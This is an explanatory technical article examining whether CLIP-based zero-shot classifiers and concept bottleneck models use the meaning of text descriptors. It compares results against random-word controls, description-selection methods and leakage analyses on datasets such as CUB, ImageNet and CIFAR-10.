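| Birds | 51.28% | 52.23% ("bird") | 52.62% ("land use") |

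On pets, the word's meaning clearly matters, since the right word helps and all four wrong ones hurt. But the largest gain in the table, eight points on satellite images, is almost as large when the prompt uses "food" instead of the right word. On birds, "land use" and "food" both do better than "bird". Someone who tested only the right words would have attributed the whole improvement to their meaning.

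### Every prompt contains the class name

The WaffleCLIP experiments undermine one argument for the use claim. Higher accuracy with descriptors is no evidence that the classifier uses them as information about stripes or beaks, because text without that information raises accuracy about as much. Roth and colleagues recommend their method as an easy first test for anyone proposing a new set of descriptions.

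Menon and Vondrick also report a result that random words would be less likely to reproduce. They added two classes to ImageNet's test images that became widely known only after CLIP's training: the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle. With descriptors, the ten best matches for each class included all its new images. With the name alone, they included one image of the ship, which had the ship's name written on it, and none of the game. Random words would be very unlikely to describe what Wordle looks like. But the test covers only two classes with five images each, and descriptors can add much more information to a name CLIP has never learned than to "hen" or "waffle".

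They also edited descriptors to correct a bias. GPT-3's description of a wedding included a groom in a tuxedo, and the classifier often missed weddings from other cultures, so they added versions with a kimono or a dashiki, a garment common in West Africa. Recognition of those weddings improved considerably. But the new classifier predicts "wedding" if any version scores highest, which gives that class more chances to be chosen. Replacing the clothes with random words would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra chances.

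The gains and the random-word controls do not test the score of an attribute on its own. "A photo of a hen, which has a beak." contains the word "hen", and the class name can account for most of the score. The gains and controls also do not test whether an attribute's score depends on its presence in the image, which would require images of hens with and without a visible beak. Menon and Vondrick state that a descriptor scores lower when an image of the class lacks the feature, and they support this with examples of the highest-scoring images for a descriptor. Some of their examples suggest otherwise. For instance, "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" scores highly on stock photos of jaguars, especially if the word "stock" appears in them.

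The cancellation between classes cannot explain the accuracy of a concept bottleneck such as LaBo, whose phrases omit the class name and have separate weights for each class. But Yan (2023) reports in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* that large sets of attributes from a language model perform almost the same as random words in trained classifiers too. In zero-shot classification, by contrast, accuracy collapses when the descriptors are used without the class name, according to *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026).

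## When the content of a description does matter

Random descriptors do as well as GPT-3's partly because every prompt includes the class name. To measure the effect of a description's content, an experimenter has to separate it from the effect of the name. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) presents an evaluation designed to do this. (A VLM is a vision-language model, such as CLIP.) The paper concludes that content helps, but only if the descriptions are well chosen.

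### One prompt with the class name

In this evaluation, each class has exactly one prompt that contains its name, such as "An image of apple pie." The other prompts are bare descriptions, such as "crispy brown crust". Apart from a factor for the length of the list, the score of class $c$ is

$$s(c,I)=w\,s(I,T_c)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d\in D_c}s(I,d)$$

where $T_c$ is the prompt with the name, $D_c$ is the class's list of $m$ descriptions, and $w$ is the weight of the name. At $w=0$ the classifier uses the descriptions alone, and at very large $w$ it behaves like plain CLIP.

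Random text can no longer help by averaging out interactions with the name, because the name appears in only one prompt. It can only add an arbitrary bonus or penalty to each class's score, which cancels out if the classes share the same phrases.

Ma and colleagues compared the lists of GPT-3 descriptors that Menon and Vondrick had published for each class with a random assignment of the same phrases to classes. Averaged over seven datasets, ViT-B/32 reaches 50.59% accuracy with the plain class prompt, 51.16% with the correct lists and 50.75% with the random assignment. On birds and textures, the random assignment did slightly better than the correct one. The descriptors therefore add about half a percentage point when they don't repeat the class name.

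Even that figure is on the high side, because each result uses the weight $w$ that gave the highest accuracy on that dataset. A useless list barely lowers accuracy, since a large $w$ restores the plain prompt, and it can still raise accuracy slightly by chance. With ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, randomly assigned phrases raised accuracy on textures from 55.00% to 57.18%, nearly as much as the correct ones (57.29%).

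### Selecting descriptions that separate similar classes

One reason for the small gain may be the lists themselves. A language model that describes parrots and sparrows separately will mention feathers both times, and feathers don't help to tell the two apart. Ma and colleagues therefore choose descriptions by how well CLIP's scores for them separate the classes in question. The method has four steps:

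1. For each test image, the plain class prompts determine the $k$ highest-scoring classes, usually three. These are the candidates.
2. A table $S$, computed in advance, holds the average score of every description over $n$ training images of each class.
3. For each candidate, the method keeps only those descriptions that score higher on average for this candidate than for every other candidate.
4. From these it takes the descriptions with the largest average lead, usually five.

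The average lead of description $d$ for candidate $a$ is

$$\Delta_a(d)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{a'\neq a}\left(S_{a,d}-S_{a',d}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the other candidates. For example, "sailing through the air" should distinguish an albatross from a penguin better than "is a seabird" does. With invented scores, multiplied by 100, the selection for "albatross" could look like this:

| Description | Albatross | Penguin | Gull | Average lead for "albatross" |
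|---|---|---|---|---|
| is a seabird | 24.0 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 0.15 |
| sailing through the air | 22.5 | 18.0 | 21.5 | 2.75 |
| long, narrow wings | 21.8 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 2.00 |
| black and white plumage | 21.0 | 23.5 | 20.0 | Excluded (penguin is higher) |

"Is a seabird" has the highest score for albatrosses but is the least useful of the three phrases that qualify. The method compares a phrase's score for one class only with the same phrase's scores for other classes, so it doesn't matter that some phrases score high on every photograph.

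The method is "training-free" in that it adjusts no weights, but unlike Menon and Vondrick's descriptors, it needs labelled images. For the table $S$, it uses 20 images per class for flowers, 29 for birds and 732 for ImageNet, where the total is 732,000.

The table below gives the results for ViT-B/32 with one prompt containing the class name for each class. The last column uses a pool of phrases that Ma and colleagues label "Random".

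| Dataset | Plain class prompt | GPT-3's lists | Same phrases, random assignment | Five selected phrases | Five selected from the "Random" pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87% | 61.99% | 61.88% | 62.57% | 62.18% |
| ImageNet, newer test set | 54.74% | 55.09% | 54.86% | 55.48% | 55.22% |
| Birds (CUB) | 51.69% | 51.79% | 52.00% | 53.80% | 52.31% |
| Satellite images | 40.92% | 43.31% | 41.46% | 49.89% | 40.82% |
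| Scenes | 39.01% | 39.91% | 38.98% | 42.64% | 40.44% |
| Textures | 43.09% | 43.09% | 43.24% | 47.23% | 44.73% |
| Flowers | 62.81% | 62.97% | 62.81% | 66.37% | 66.12% |
| Average | 50.59% | 51.16% | 50.75% | 54.00% | 51.69% |

Selecting phrases adds 3.4 points to the plain prompt, about six times as much as GPT-3's own lists add, although the phrases come from the same pool. But this gain could come from the labelled images, because with enough phrases to choose from, some will separate two classes by accident, whatever they mean.

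The "Random" pool helps distinguish these explanations. If its phrases carry no information about the classes, then about a third of the gain, and nearly all of it on flowers, comes from the labelled images alone. The remaining 2.3 points are better evidence for content, because both columns use five phrases per class and the same selection method. Much of this difference comes from satellite images, where the ordinary pool leads by nine points. That result may not carry over to larger models. With ViT-L/14 and a different pool, selected phrases reach 55.68% on satellite images and randomly assigned ones reach 56.39%. Selection still helps on birds (66.59% against 63.38%) and flowers (80.45% against 74.86%).

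Ma and colleagues also put the class name back into every prompt and compared their selection with WaffleCLIP. Using five selected descriptions per class does better than WaffleCLIP on five of the seven datasets (55.89% against 52.38% on birds, for example), but worse on both versions of ImageNet. With only five labelled images per species, the selection still reaches 54.00% on birds.

In another experiment, a class's score is its highest descriptor score instead of the mean. Roth and colleagues saw accuracy drop under this rule, but with selected descriptions it reaches 55.62% on birds and 68.28% on flowers, compared with 52.47% and 64.01% for the mean over GPT-3's lists. A single description can therefore improve a prediction if it separates the right classes.

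But the selected phrases are not always true. For one photograph, the phrases selected for the Eastern Towhee include "greenish upperparts", although the bird's upperparts are black or brown. The texture class "stained" gets "stretchy and flexible" and "Curved teardrop shapes". Like LaBo's selection method, this one checks only that CLIP's scores for a phrase differ between classes.

### Descriptors taken from images

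Another way to choose descriptors is to match them to parts of an image. In *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2024) use CLIP's internal features to find the most prominent area of an image and divide it into regions, such as a snout or an ear. They draw a red circle around one region at a time, which makes CLIP's image vector depend more on that region. Then they pick the best-matching phrases from a list of 4,229 descriptors that contain no class names.

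To check that these phrases are relevant, Sammani and Deligiannis add them to existing descriptor lists for zero-shot classification on ImageNet. Accuracy rises by 2.05 to 3.75 points over the existing descriptors alone, depending on the version of CLIP. It goes from 74.69% to 76.74% with ViT-L/14 and from 68.47% to 72.22% with a large ResNet.

The comparison has no random-word control, and every prompt contains the class name. The lists also get longer, but this alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since Roth and colleagues found that doubling the number of random descriptors changes little.

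The source of the new descriptors is a bigger problem. For each predicted class, Sammani and Deligiannis find the two most similar classes according to CLIP's text encoder and extract descriptors from those classes' images. These images come from ImageNet's validation set, which they also use to measure accuracy. They add no descriptors to classes for which the new phrases introduced noise. Both decisions could raise the measured accuracy even if CLIP did not use the phrases' meaning. A control with the same number of random phrases, chosen with the same access to the validation images, would show how much of the gain remains.

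### Which descriptions CLIP scores highest

The experiments above start from phrases a language model wrote to describe a class. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) instead trained a language model to write text that CLIP scores highly, then examined what the text was about.

They used Mistral-7B, a small language model, and asked it 25 questions about each class, such as what a photo of a grape hyacinth looks like. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher reward. The reward for a text $d$ about class $c$ is

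$$R(d)=\frac{\tau}{|X_c|}\sum_{I\in X_c}s(I,d)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where $X_c$ is a set of images of the class and $\tau$ is a constant. The KL term measures how far the language model has moved from its original version, and $\beta$ sets the size of this penalty, which keeps the text readable.

After training, the model writes 25 descriptions per class, and the classifier averages over them. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues ran this procedure for seven CLIP-like models on six datasets of flowers, pets, birds, dogs, aircraft and cars. The descriptions gave higher accuracy than OpenAI's 80 templates in 33 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset. The analysis covers only these 33.

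ChatGPT then separated informative descriptions from "spurious" ones, which contain no information about the class, such as "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name. Among the informative descriptions, it separated those that mention the class's appearance from those that do not, such as a statement that the bobolink is a North American bird. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues manually checked 2,100 descriptions and agreed with ChatGPT on whether a description was informative in 86.3% of cases and on whether it mentioned appearance in 88.1%.

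Spurious descriptions were responsible for almost all of the improvement, or contributed considerably to it, in 26 of the 33 combinations. In 19 combinations the informative descriptions raised accuracy on their own, and in 15 of these the non-visual ones were the main cause or a considerable one. The results for CLIP itself differ between datasets:

| Descriptions used | Flowers | Pets | Birds (CUB) | Dogs |
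|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 80 templates | 63.31% | 84.68% | 51.48% | 59.59% |
| All 25 descriptions | 73.65% | 88.34% | 53.54% | 61.49% |
| Spurious only | 72.19% | 87.49% | 46.50% | 60.71% |
| Informative only | 73.77% | 87.90% | 52.88% | 60.34% |
| Informative, visual | 66.92% | 86.18% | 53.40% | 55.79% |
| Informative, non-visual | 73.54% | 87.35% | 50.36% | 60.56% |

On flowers, spurious text with no information about the flower gives most of a ten-point gain in accuracy, and visual descriptions do much worse than non-visual ones. On birds, spurious text instead lowers accuracy by five points, and only visual descriptions clearly beat the templates. So the evidence that CLIP doesn't use visual descriptions is weakest on birds, the dataset that concept bottlenecks use most often.

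The comparison between visual and non-visual descriptions is flawed because the groups differ in size. On dogs, for example, the percentages work out to about four visual and eight non-visual descriptions per class. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues report accuracy for both groups in 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the larger group does better in 12 of them. The training may have produced more of the kind of text that works best for each model, or a longer list may average out more errors. Comparing groups of equal size would distinguish between these explanations.

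The reward also favours spurious text because it depends only on how well the text matches images of its own class, not on whether it matches images of other classes less well. A phrase that often accompanies photographs on the web can raise the score for every class, which increases the reward but does not help to tell the classes apart. The text with the highest reward is therefore not necessarily the text that CLIP relies on to recognise a class.

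Which descriptions help also depends on the model. The descriptions written for CLIP often mention a flower's family and size, while those for ALIGN more often mention its parts and colour. When Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave CLIP the descriptions written for ALIGN, its accuracy on flowers fell from 73.65% to 69.82%. If only their meaning to a human reader mattered, the descriptions should be about equally useful to both models.

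Newer models do not make more use of informative descriptions in these experiments. For SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, fewer than a quarter of the descriptions were informative on five of the six datasets. Adding "Click to enlarge." to the plain prompt raised its accuracy on dogs from 77.23% to 78.24% but slightly lowered CLIP's. Descriptions add little when a model can already recognise the classes from their names. DFN, a model trained on more carefully filtered data, recognises 87.25% of the birds with OpenAI's templates. The new descriptions raise this only to 87.78%, and just 0.32% of them are informative.

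### Classifying from descriptions alone

A fair test of whether content matters would leave out the class name and compare the descriptions with an equal number of random ones. If the test used labelled images to select descriptions, it would have to select both sets in the same way. The descriptions would also have to differ between classes. Parrots and sparrows both have feathers, so if CLIP can't distinguish them using the phrase "has feathers", that isn't evidence that it ignores the phrase.

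Ma and colleagues come closest to this test when they set the weight of the class name to zero. For these experiments they asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, what distinguishes each class from the classes that CLIP tends to confuse it with. They then compared the correct lists with a random assignment of phrases and with their own selection. All results are for ViT-B/32:

| Dataset (number of classes) | Guessing | Random assignment | Llama 3's lists | Selected phrases | Plain class prompt, for comparison |
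|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000) | 0.1% | 0.08% | 11.65% | 50.16% | 61.87% |
| Scenes (365) | 0.3% | 0.11% | 21.36% | 36.36% | 39.01% |
| Birds (200) | 0.5% | 0.43% | 3.47% | 41.53% | 51.69% |
| Flowers (102) | 1.0% | 1.01% | 3.19% | 51.52% | 62.81% |
| Textures (47) | 2.1% | 2.45% | 17.77% | 43.09% | 43.09% |
| Satellite images (10) | 10.0% | 11.61% | 28.11% | 43.24% | 40.92% |

The high figures for the selected phrases depend partly on the class name. The method uses the plain class prompts to pick three candidate classes, then uses the phrases to choose among them. The other two columns must come from a choice among all classes, because random phrases could not otherwise score as low as 0.08% on ImageNet. A random guess among three candidates would be right at most a third of the time. The selected phrases beat this on every dataset, so they carry information about the classes.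 But the method chose them using labelled images, and the table does not include random phrases chosen in the same way.

The results for Llama 3's lists are lower but easier to interpret. They involve no class names, no shortlist and no selection on labelled images. Randomly assigning phrases from the same pool to classes gives accuracy close to guessing, but with the correct lists CLIP is right on ImageNet more than a hundred times as often as guessing would be. The content of a description therefore does affect CLIP's scores in a way that fits the class it describes.

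How much it helps depends on the dataset. With the lists, CLIP identifies 21.36% of scenes, more than half as many as with the class names, but only 3.47% of birds and 3.19% of flowers. This may be because a scene description can name objects that CLIP recognises well, while bird species often differ in the colour or pattern of a small part of the body. Long prompts can make such tests harder than necessary. Ma and colleagues note that VL-Taboo, a test from 2022, lowered accuracy by putting all of a class's attributes into one prompt.

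Low accuracy on birds does not prove that the individual attribute scores are wrong. A list of phrases can fail because the phrases fit several species, or because CLIP scores some phrases higher on every photograph, which favours any class whose list includes them. A trained classifier can correct for both by giving each phrase its own weight.

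## Why a bottleneck of random words classifies well

A trained final layer can correct for phrases that score high on every photograph. The same flexibility lets it classify images using unrelated phrases, as Yan found on CUB's 200 bird species. In this experiment, CLIP ViT-B/32 scores each photograph against a list of phrases, and a linear classifier learns to predict the species from the scores. The phrases don't include a class name, so the averaging effect behind WaffleCLIP does not apply.

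The experiment compares three lists. GPT-3 wrote the first when asked which visual features distinguish each species in a photo. The second consists of random phrases, each with one to five words from the whole English vocabulary. The third consists of phrases that combine one to three random colours with the word "wings", such as "red wings".

With 512 phrases, random words classify birds as accurately as GPT-3's attributes. Cutting the random list to 256 phrases lowers accuracy only slightly, but with 64 it is far less accurate than GPT-3's attributes. Phrases about coloured wings do worse than random words when the list is long and better when it is short.

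Wang and Paschke (2026) ran a similar test on CIFAR-10's ten classes in *Concept Flow Models*. Eight random phrases give 63.46% accuracy, 64 give 89.78% and 512 give 92.63%. A linear probe on CLIP's image vectors, which uses no concepts, reaches 94.59%.

### How a linear classifier gets around the words

The number 512 is the length of the vectors in ViT-B/32, and this is no coincidence. Let $f$ be an image vector and $t_1,\dots,t_k$ the vectors of the phrases, all of length 1. The concept scores are the dot products $f\cdot t_i$. The final layer multiplies each score by a weight $v_i$ and adds up the results:

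$$\sum_i v_i\,(f\cdot t_i)=f\cdot\Big(\sum_i v_i\,t_i\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of the image vector with one vector, a mixture of the phrase vectors. A linear probe also computes one dot product per class, $f\cdot w$. If some mixture of the phrase vectors equals $w$, the bottleneck can give the class the same score as the probe on every image.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Suppose that woodpeckers differ from other birds only in the first entry of the image vector, so that the probe uses the class weight $(1, 0)$. The bottleneck has two phrases, "tariff spoon" with the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and "eleven gravel" with the vector $(0.8, -0.6)$. The class weight is a mixture of the two:

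$$0.6\times(0.6,\,0.8)+0.8\times(0.8,\,-0.6)=(1,\,0)$$

The bottleneck therefore reproduces the probe with the weights 0.6 and 0.8:

| Image vector | Score for "tariff spoon" | Score for "eleven gravel" | Weighted sum | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean. An explanation for the image in the top row would list "tariff spoon" with a contribution of 0.58 and "eleven gravel" with 0.22. If the same two vectors belonged to "a red head" and "a barred back", the contributions would be identical, and a reader would probably accept those phrases as reasons for the classification.

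Requiring all weights to be positive, as in LaBo, does not prevent this. The prediction depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding the same constant to a phrase's weight for every class changes all class scores equally, so a large enough constant makes every weight positive without changing any prediction.

High accuracy with a long concept list is therefore no evidence for the use claim, that the classifier uses the scores as information about the named concepts. The presence claim is separate, because a score for "a red head" could follow red heads perfectly even if a bottleneck of random words were just as accurate.

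Being able to correct predictions by hand doesn't settle the use claim either. In Yan's examples, changing one attribute's score by 0.03 corrects the predicted species. But 0.03 is a large change because CLIP's scores span a narrow range. In a linear classifier, a large change to any score with different weights for the two species can reverse the prediction. Raising the score for a random phrase like "tariff spoon" would also make "woodpecker" more likely. A better test would be to have people correct many scores to match the photographs, then compare the gain in accuracy with the gain from equally large changes to other scores.

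### The phrases need not be perpendicular

The argument requires only that the phrase vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. Any class weight vector with 512 entries is a mixture of 512 independent phrase vectors. The argument therefore depends on the rank of the table of phrase vectors, which is the number of independent vectors in it. Yan suggests that random words work because their vectors are nearly orthogonal, or perpendicular. Perpendicular vectors, like the two in the example above, make the weights easy to find, but the argument does not require them.

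The distinction matters because the vectors for CLIP's phrases are far from perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 in one version of the model. Two phrases with this similarity could have the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.69, 0.72)$. To produce the class weight $(0, 1)$, the final layer needs about 1.38 times the second vector minus 0.95 times the first. The layer can still produce the class weight, but the coefficients have opposite signs and are larger than perpendicular vectors would require. At a similarity of 0.99, they grow to about 7.1 and −7.0.

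Weights this large take longer to learn, and they amplify any small error in the scores. Penalties on weight size also discourage them. This could explain the result for the coloured wings, whose vectors presumably point in similar directions. A mixture of "red wings" and "yellow wings" that picks out the shape of a bill would need extreme weights, if it exists at all.

Slow training may also explain why random words do not always match meaningful ones. With 400 phrases on CUB, Wang and Paschke report accuracies of 52.23% for random words, 65.13% for LaBo's concepts and 71.68% for the linear probe. They used the same version of CLIP as Yan, who saw little loss in accuracy with only 256 random words. But they trained for at most 200 passes through the data and stopped after five passes without improvement, whereas Yan allowed up to 5,000 passes. LaBo also had an advantage because it used labelled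 images to select its concepts, while the random phrases came straight from a pool. Neither paper separates the effect of training length from that of concept selection.

### Fewer words than dimensions

Srivastava and colleagues proved a theorem about what happens when the list is shorter than the vector. They consider a concept layer with completely random weights, drawn from a normal distribution, in place of the vectors of random words. Let $d$ be the length of the feature vector, $k$ the number of concepts and $w$ the weights of a linear classifier that works directly on the features. The final layer tries to imitate this classifier using only the $k$ concept scores. Averaged over random concept layers, the expected squared error $E(k)$ of the best imitation satisfies

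$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{for } k<d\\[6pt] 0 & \text{for } k\ge d\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most.

The factor $1-k/d$ is the average share of the squared length of $w$ that the final layer cannot reproduce. The layer can produce any linear combination of the $k$ concept vectors, and these combinations form a $k$-dimensional subspace. A random subspace of that dimension captures, on average, a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. The error from the missing part of $w$ is at most that part's squared length times the largest variance.

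In the two-dimensional example, "tariff spoon" alone captures 36% of the squared length of $(1, 0)$ and "eleven gravel" alone captures 64%. The average is 50%, which is $k/d$ for one concept in two dimensions.

For vectors of length 512, the bound allows half of the maximum error with 256 concepts and 87.5% with 64. The real loss is often much smaller. With 64 random phrases, CIFAR-10 accuracy is within five points of the linear probe's. The bound overstates the error because features vary much less in most directions than in the widest one. The bottleneck also doesn't have to reproduce the probe's scores, as long as the right class gets the highest score. There are more ways to achieve this with ten easily distinguished classes than with 200 bird species, which fits the sharp drop Yan saw with 64 random words on CUB.

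The theorem's result of zero error once $k$ reaches $d$ holds for any $d$ independent vectors, including word vectors. The bound for shorter lists assumes random directions, so word vectors can do worse because they crowd together in one region.

Short lists are therefore a better place to look for an effect of meaning. To find such lists, Yan first trains a small number of vectors to separate the classes, keeping the vectors close to the region where CLIP places phrases, then replaces each vector with the most similar GPT-3 attribute. On CUB, 32 attributes chosen this way reach 60.27%, compared with 40.58% for 32 drawn evenly from the same pool.

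The gain shows that the choice of attributes matters, but labelled images guided that choice. When Yan took the candidate attributes from descriptions of ImageNet's classes instead of CUB's, accuracy was 60.41%. ImageNet also contains birds, so those candidates were partly relevant, but the method evidently didn't need descriptions of CUB's 200 species. Using the same procedure to choose 32 phrases from a large pool of random words would show how much of the accuracy comes from selection alone.

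### The number of effective concepts

A long list need not be a problem if each class uses only a few of its concepts. Srivastava and colleagues therefore measure the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with non-zero weight in the prediction of a class:

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac{n_1+n_2+\dots+n_C}{C}$$

$C$ is the number of classes, and $n_c$ is the number of concepts with a non-zero weight for class $c$ in the final layer. If three classes use 3, 5 and 7 concepts, the NEC is 5. Srivastava and colleagues recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can check five reasons and five random scores aren't enough to rebuild an arbitrary weight vector for a class.

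To reach that value, they train the final layer with a strong penalty on its weights and relax the penalty step by step until the NEC is close to the target. Then they delete the smallest weights. The table gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5. "CLIP" means the ResNet50 version. The other backbones are ordinary image networks: a ResNet-18 already trained on CUB's species and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

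| Concept layer | ImageNet, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CUB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 18.04% | 25.37% | 41.49% | 68.91% |
| Label-free CBM | 52.88% | 31.35% | 60.30% | 53.51% |
| LaBo | 24.27% | 41.97% | Needs CLIP | Needs CLIP |
| Yan's method | 3.77% | 3.63% | Needs CLIP | Needs CLIP |
| VLG-CBM, trained on an object detector's labels | 59.74% | 60.38% | 73.15% | 75.79% |

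On ImageNet with CLIP, Label-free CBM is almost 35 points ahead of random weights, so its concept layer contributes something that random directions lack. On CUB with CLIP, the lead is only six points. LaBo's lead, by contrast, is small on ImageNet and larger on CUB.

With the ResNet-18, random weights beat Label-free CBM on birds by 15 points. Training on CUB has probably already arranged this network's features by species, so almost any direction would separate some species from others. The final layer can use the best five of 512 random directions for each species. Label-free CBM's directions copy CLIP's scores, and CLIP separates bird species less well than a network trained on them. At an NEC of 5, random weights reach 68.91%, only seven points below the method of Srivastava and colleagues. For backbones that have already learned the task, this contradicts their view that accuracy at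 this NEC is a good measure of the meaning in a concept layer.

The very low results for Yan's method are also a misleading measure of its concepts. Its final layer gives every concept a weight for every class, so it can reach an NEC of 5 only by cutting the whole list to five concepts, which all 200 species must share. The random layer can keep all 512 directions and give each species its own five, because NEC counts the concepts used per class, not the total available.

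The advantage of a trained concept layer also shrinks as the limit rises. Averaged over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, Label-free CBM reaches 62.24% on ImageNet with CLIP and random weights reach 39.63%, a gap of 22.61 points. Label-free CBM usually uses 25 to 35 concepts per class, at the upper end of this range.

### Showing only the largest reasons

Many explanations display a handful of concepts and leave out the rest. Srivastava and colleagues tested on CUB whether the displayed concepts are enough to explain the prediction. For each class they kept the five concepts with the largest weights, set all other weights to zero and counted how many predictions changed:

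| Model | Predictions that change |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained at an NEC of 5 | 0.12% |
| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| Yan's method | 98.34% |

When Label-free CBM is limited to the five most important concepts for each class, it predicts a different species from the full model for about half of the photographs. For those photographs, an explanation that shows only these concepts omits information that decided the prediction. The model trained at an NEC of 5 is almost certain to predict the same species under this limit, because most of its classes have few or no other weights to delete.

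The test is somewhat harsh on the other models. Srivastava and colleagues did not retrain the final layer after deleting weights, and the deletion can raise or lower the scores of whole classes, which changes predictions even if the remaining concepts are informative. The concepts with the largest weights also do not always contribute the most to the score of a particular image. But the result is consistent with the geometry, because if a class weight is a mixture of hundreds of phrase vectors, five of them will usually approximate it poorly.

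Even with a low NEC, the remaining scores can be wrong. Limiting the number of concepts makes it hard to rebuild the image vector from unrelated scores, but a single score for "a yellow colour" can still leak that the object is a lemon.

### Splitting the decision into steps

Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model restricts the use of concepts in another way. It arranges the classes in a tree by clustering the average image vector of each class. For CIFAR-10, the top of the tree separates animals from vehicles, and later branches separate kinds of animal. Each branching point, or node, has its own concepts and its own small linear classifier, which gives a probability for each branch. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, up to a correction factor for each class.

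The design keeps concepts from one part of the tree out of decisions in another. In an ordinary bottleneck, "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" were among the highest-scoring concepts for a photograph of a cat. In the tree, these concepts belong to the vehicle branch and can't affect the choice between cat and dog.

The tree also makes random words less useful. Each node has to separate its branches with its own phrases, so a tree with four nodes needs roughly four times as many as a flat bottleneck. On CIFAR-10 with random phrases, the accuracies are:

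| Random phrases in total | Flat bottleneck | Tree with four nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.46% | 30.11% |
| 32 | 84.01% | 60.76% |
| 64 | 89.78% | 75.95% |
| 128 | 91.26% | 86.30% |
| 512 | 92.63% | 90.39% |

Leakage takes more random phrases in a tree, but it still happens. With 512 random phrases, or 128 per node, the tree is about as accurate as a flat bottleneck with 128. Adding nodes reduces leakage further. With 60 random phrases in total, accuracy falls from 88.41% for one node to 54.05% for nine. But a deeper tree also leaves fewer meaningful concepts for each node, and Wang and Paschke found that accuracy with meaningful concepts falls with depth too.

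They measure the benefit of meaningful phrases as the accuracy gained by replacing random phrases with them, divided by the accuracy with random phrases. On CUB this ratio is 39.50% for the tree and 24.70% for LaBo. With meaningful phrases the two are almost equally accurate, at 65.68% and 65.13%. The tree's ratio is therefore higher because it is less accurate with random phrases (47.08% against 52.23%), not because it makes better use of meaningful ones.

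Another of their experiments says more about content. It compares ways to choose concepts for the tree from the phrases that a language model wrote for the classes. One way is to draw them at random. Another is to fit a sparse classifier to labelled images and keep the phrases with the largest weights. Together with the results for random words, which come from a separate set of runs, this gives a rough division of the gain:

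| Phrases in the tree | CIFAR-10 | UCF101 (human actions) | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 76.46% | 72.76% | 47.08% |
| Relevant phrases, drawn at random | 81.25% | 81.79% | 57.54% |
| Relevant phrases, chosen with labelled images | 92.26% | 85.44% | 65.79% |

On birds, relevant phrases beat random words by about ten points before any selection, and selection adds another eight. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from selection. So the content of the phrases affects a trained classifier when the list is short enough. This can happen even if the scores don't track the named attributes, since the vectors for phrases about birds may point in directions along which photographs of birds differ.

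The explanations still contain concepts that the images don't show. For a correctly classified video frame of the weightlifting exercise "clean and jerk", the tree's most active concepts include "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean". For bowling, also classified correctly, they include "colored cue ball markings", which belong to billiards.

### Two linear layers in a row

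The trained concept layer of Label-free CBM gives the final layer a second way around the concepts. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that both of its layers are linear. If $f(x)$ is the network's feature vector, $W_c$ the concept layer and $W_F$ the final layer, the class scores are

$$W_F\,W_c\,f(x)=W f(x)$$

with $W=W_FW_c$. The whole model after the backbone is therefore one linear classifier.

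To see whether the concepts matter, they trained such models with 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and with words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the models trained with either list reach more than 85% accuracy, compared with 91.30% for a linear probe on the same ResNet-50 features.

The concept layer is mathematically redundant only when the concept list is long, although Tapli and colleagues conclude that it is redundant in general. The product $W_FW_c$ can equal any linear classifier only if $W_c$ has as many independent rows as there are features. A linear layer with 20 concepts restricts the model to 20 directions, so the choice of directions matters.

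To fix this, they add a non-linear step to the concept layer, so the two layers no longer reduce to one matrix. The layer first computes linear combinations of its inputs, then replaces negative values with zero and combines the results into concept scores. With this change, using random strings instead of GPT-3's concepts lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, compared with almost no drop in the linear model.

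The drop does not prove that the non-linear model uses the meaning of relevant concepts. Its concept layer learns to copy scores from SAIL, another model that compares images with text, and each score is the dot product of SAIL's image vector and a phrase vector. If the layer copied the scores perfectly, the final layer could recover the image vector from the scores for enough random strings, just as "tariff spoon" and "eleven gravel" recover it in two dimensions. The lower accuracy must then come from imperfect copying, perhaps because scores for random strings are harder to predict from the ResNet's features. Accuracy with random strings is still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing.

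The non-linear step also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. Tapli and colleagues recover part of the loss by training the final layer to imitate the linear probe, which brings accuracy to about 85.5%. The probe doesn't use concepts, so imitating it may encourage the final layer to extract information from the concept scores that the concepts don't name. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way need further tests for leakage.

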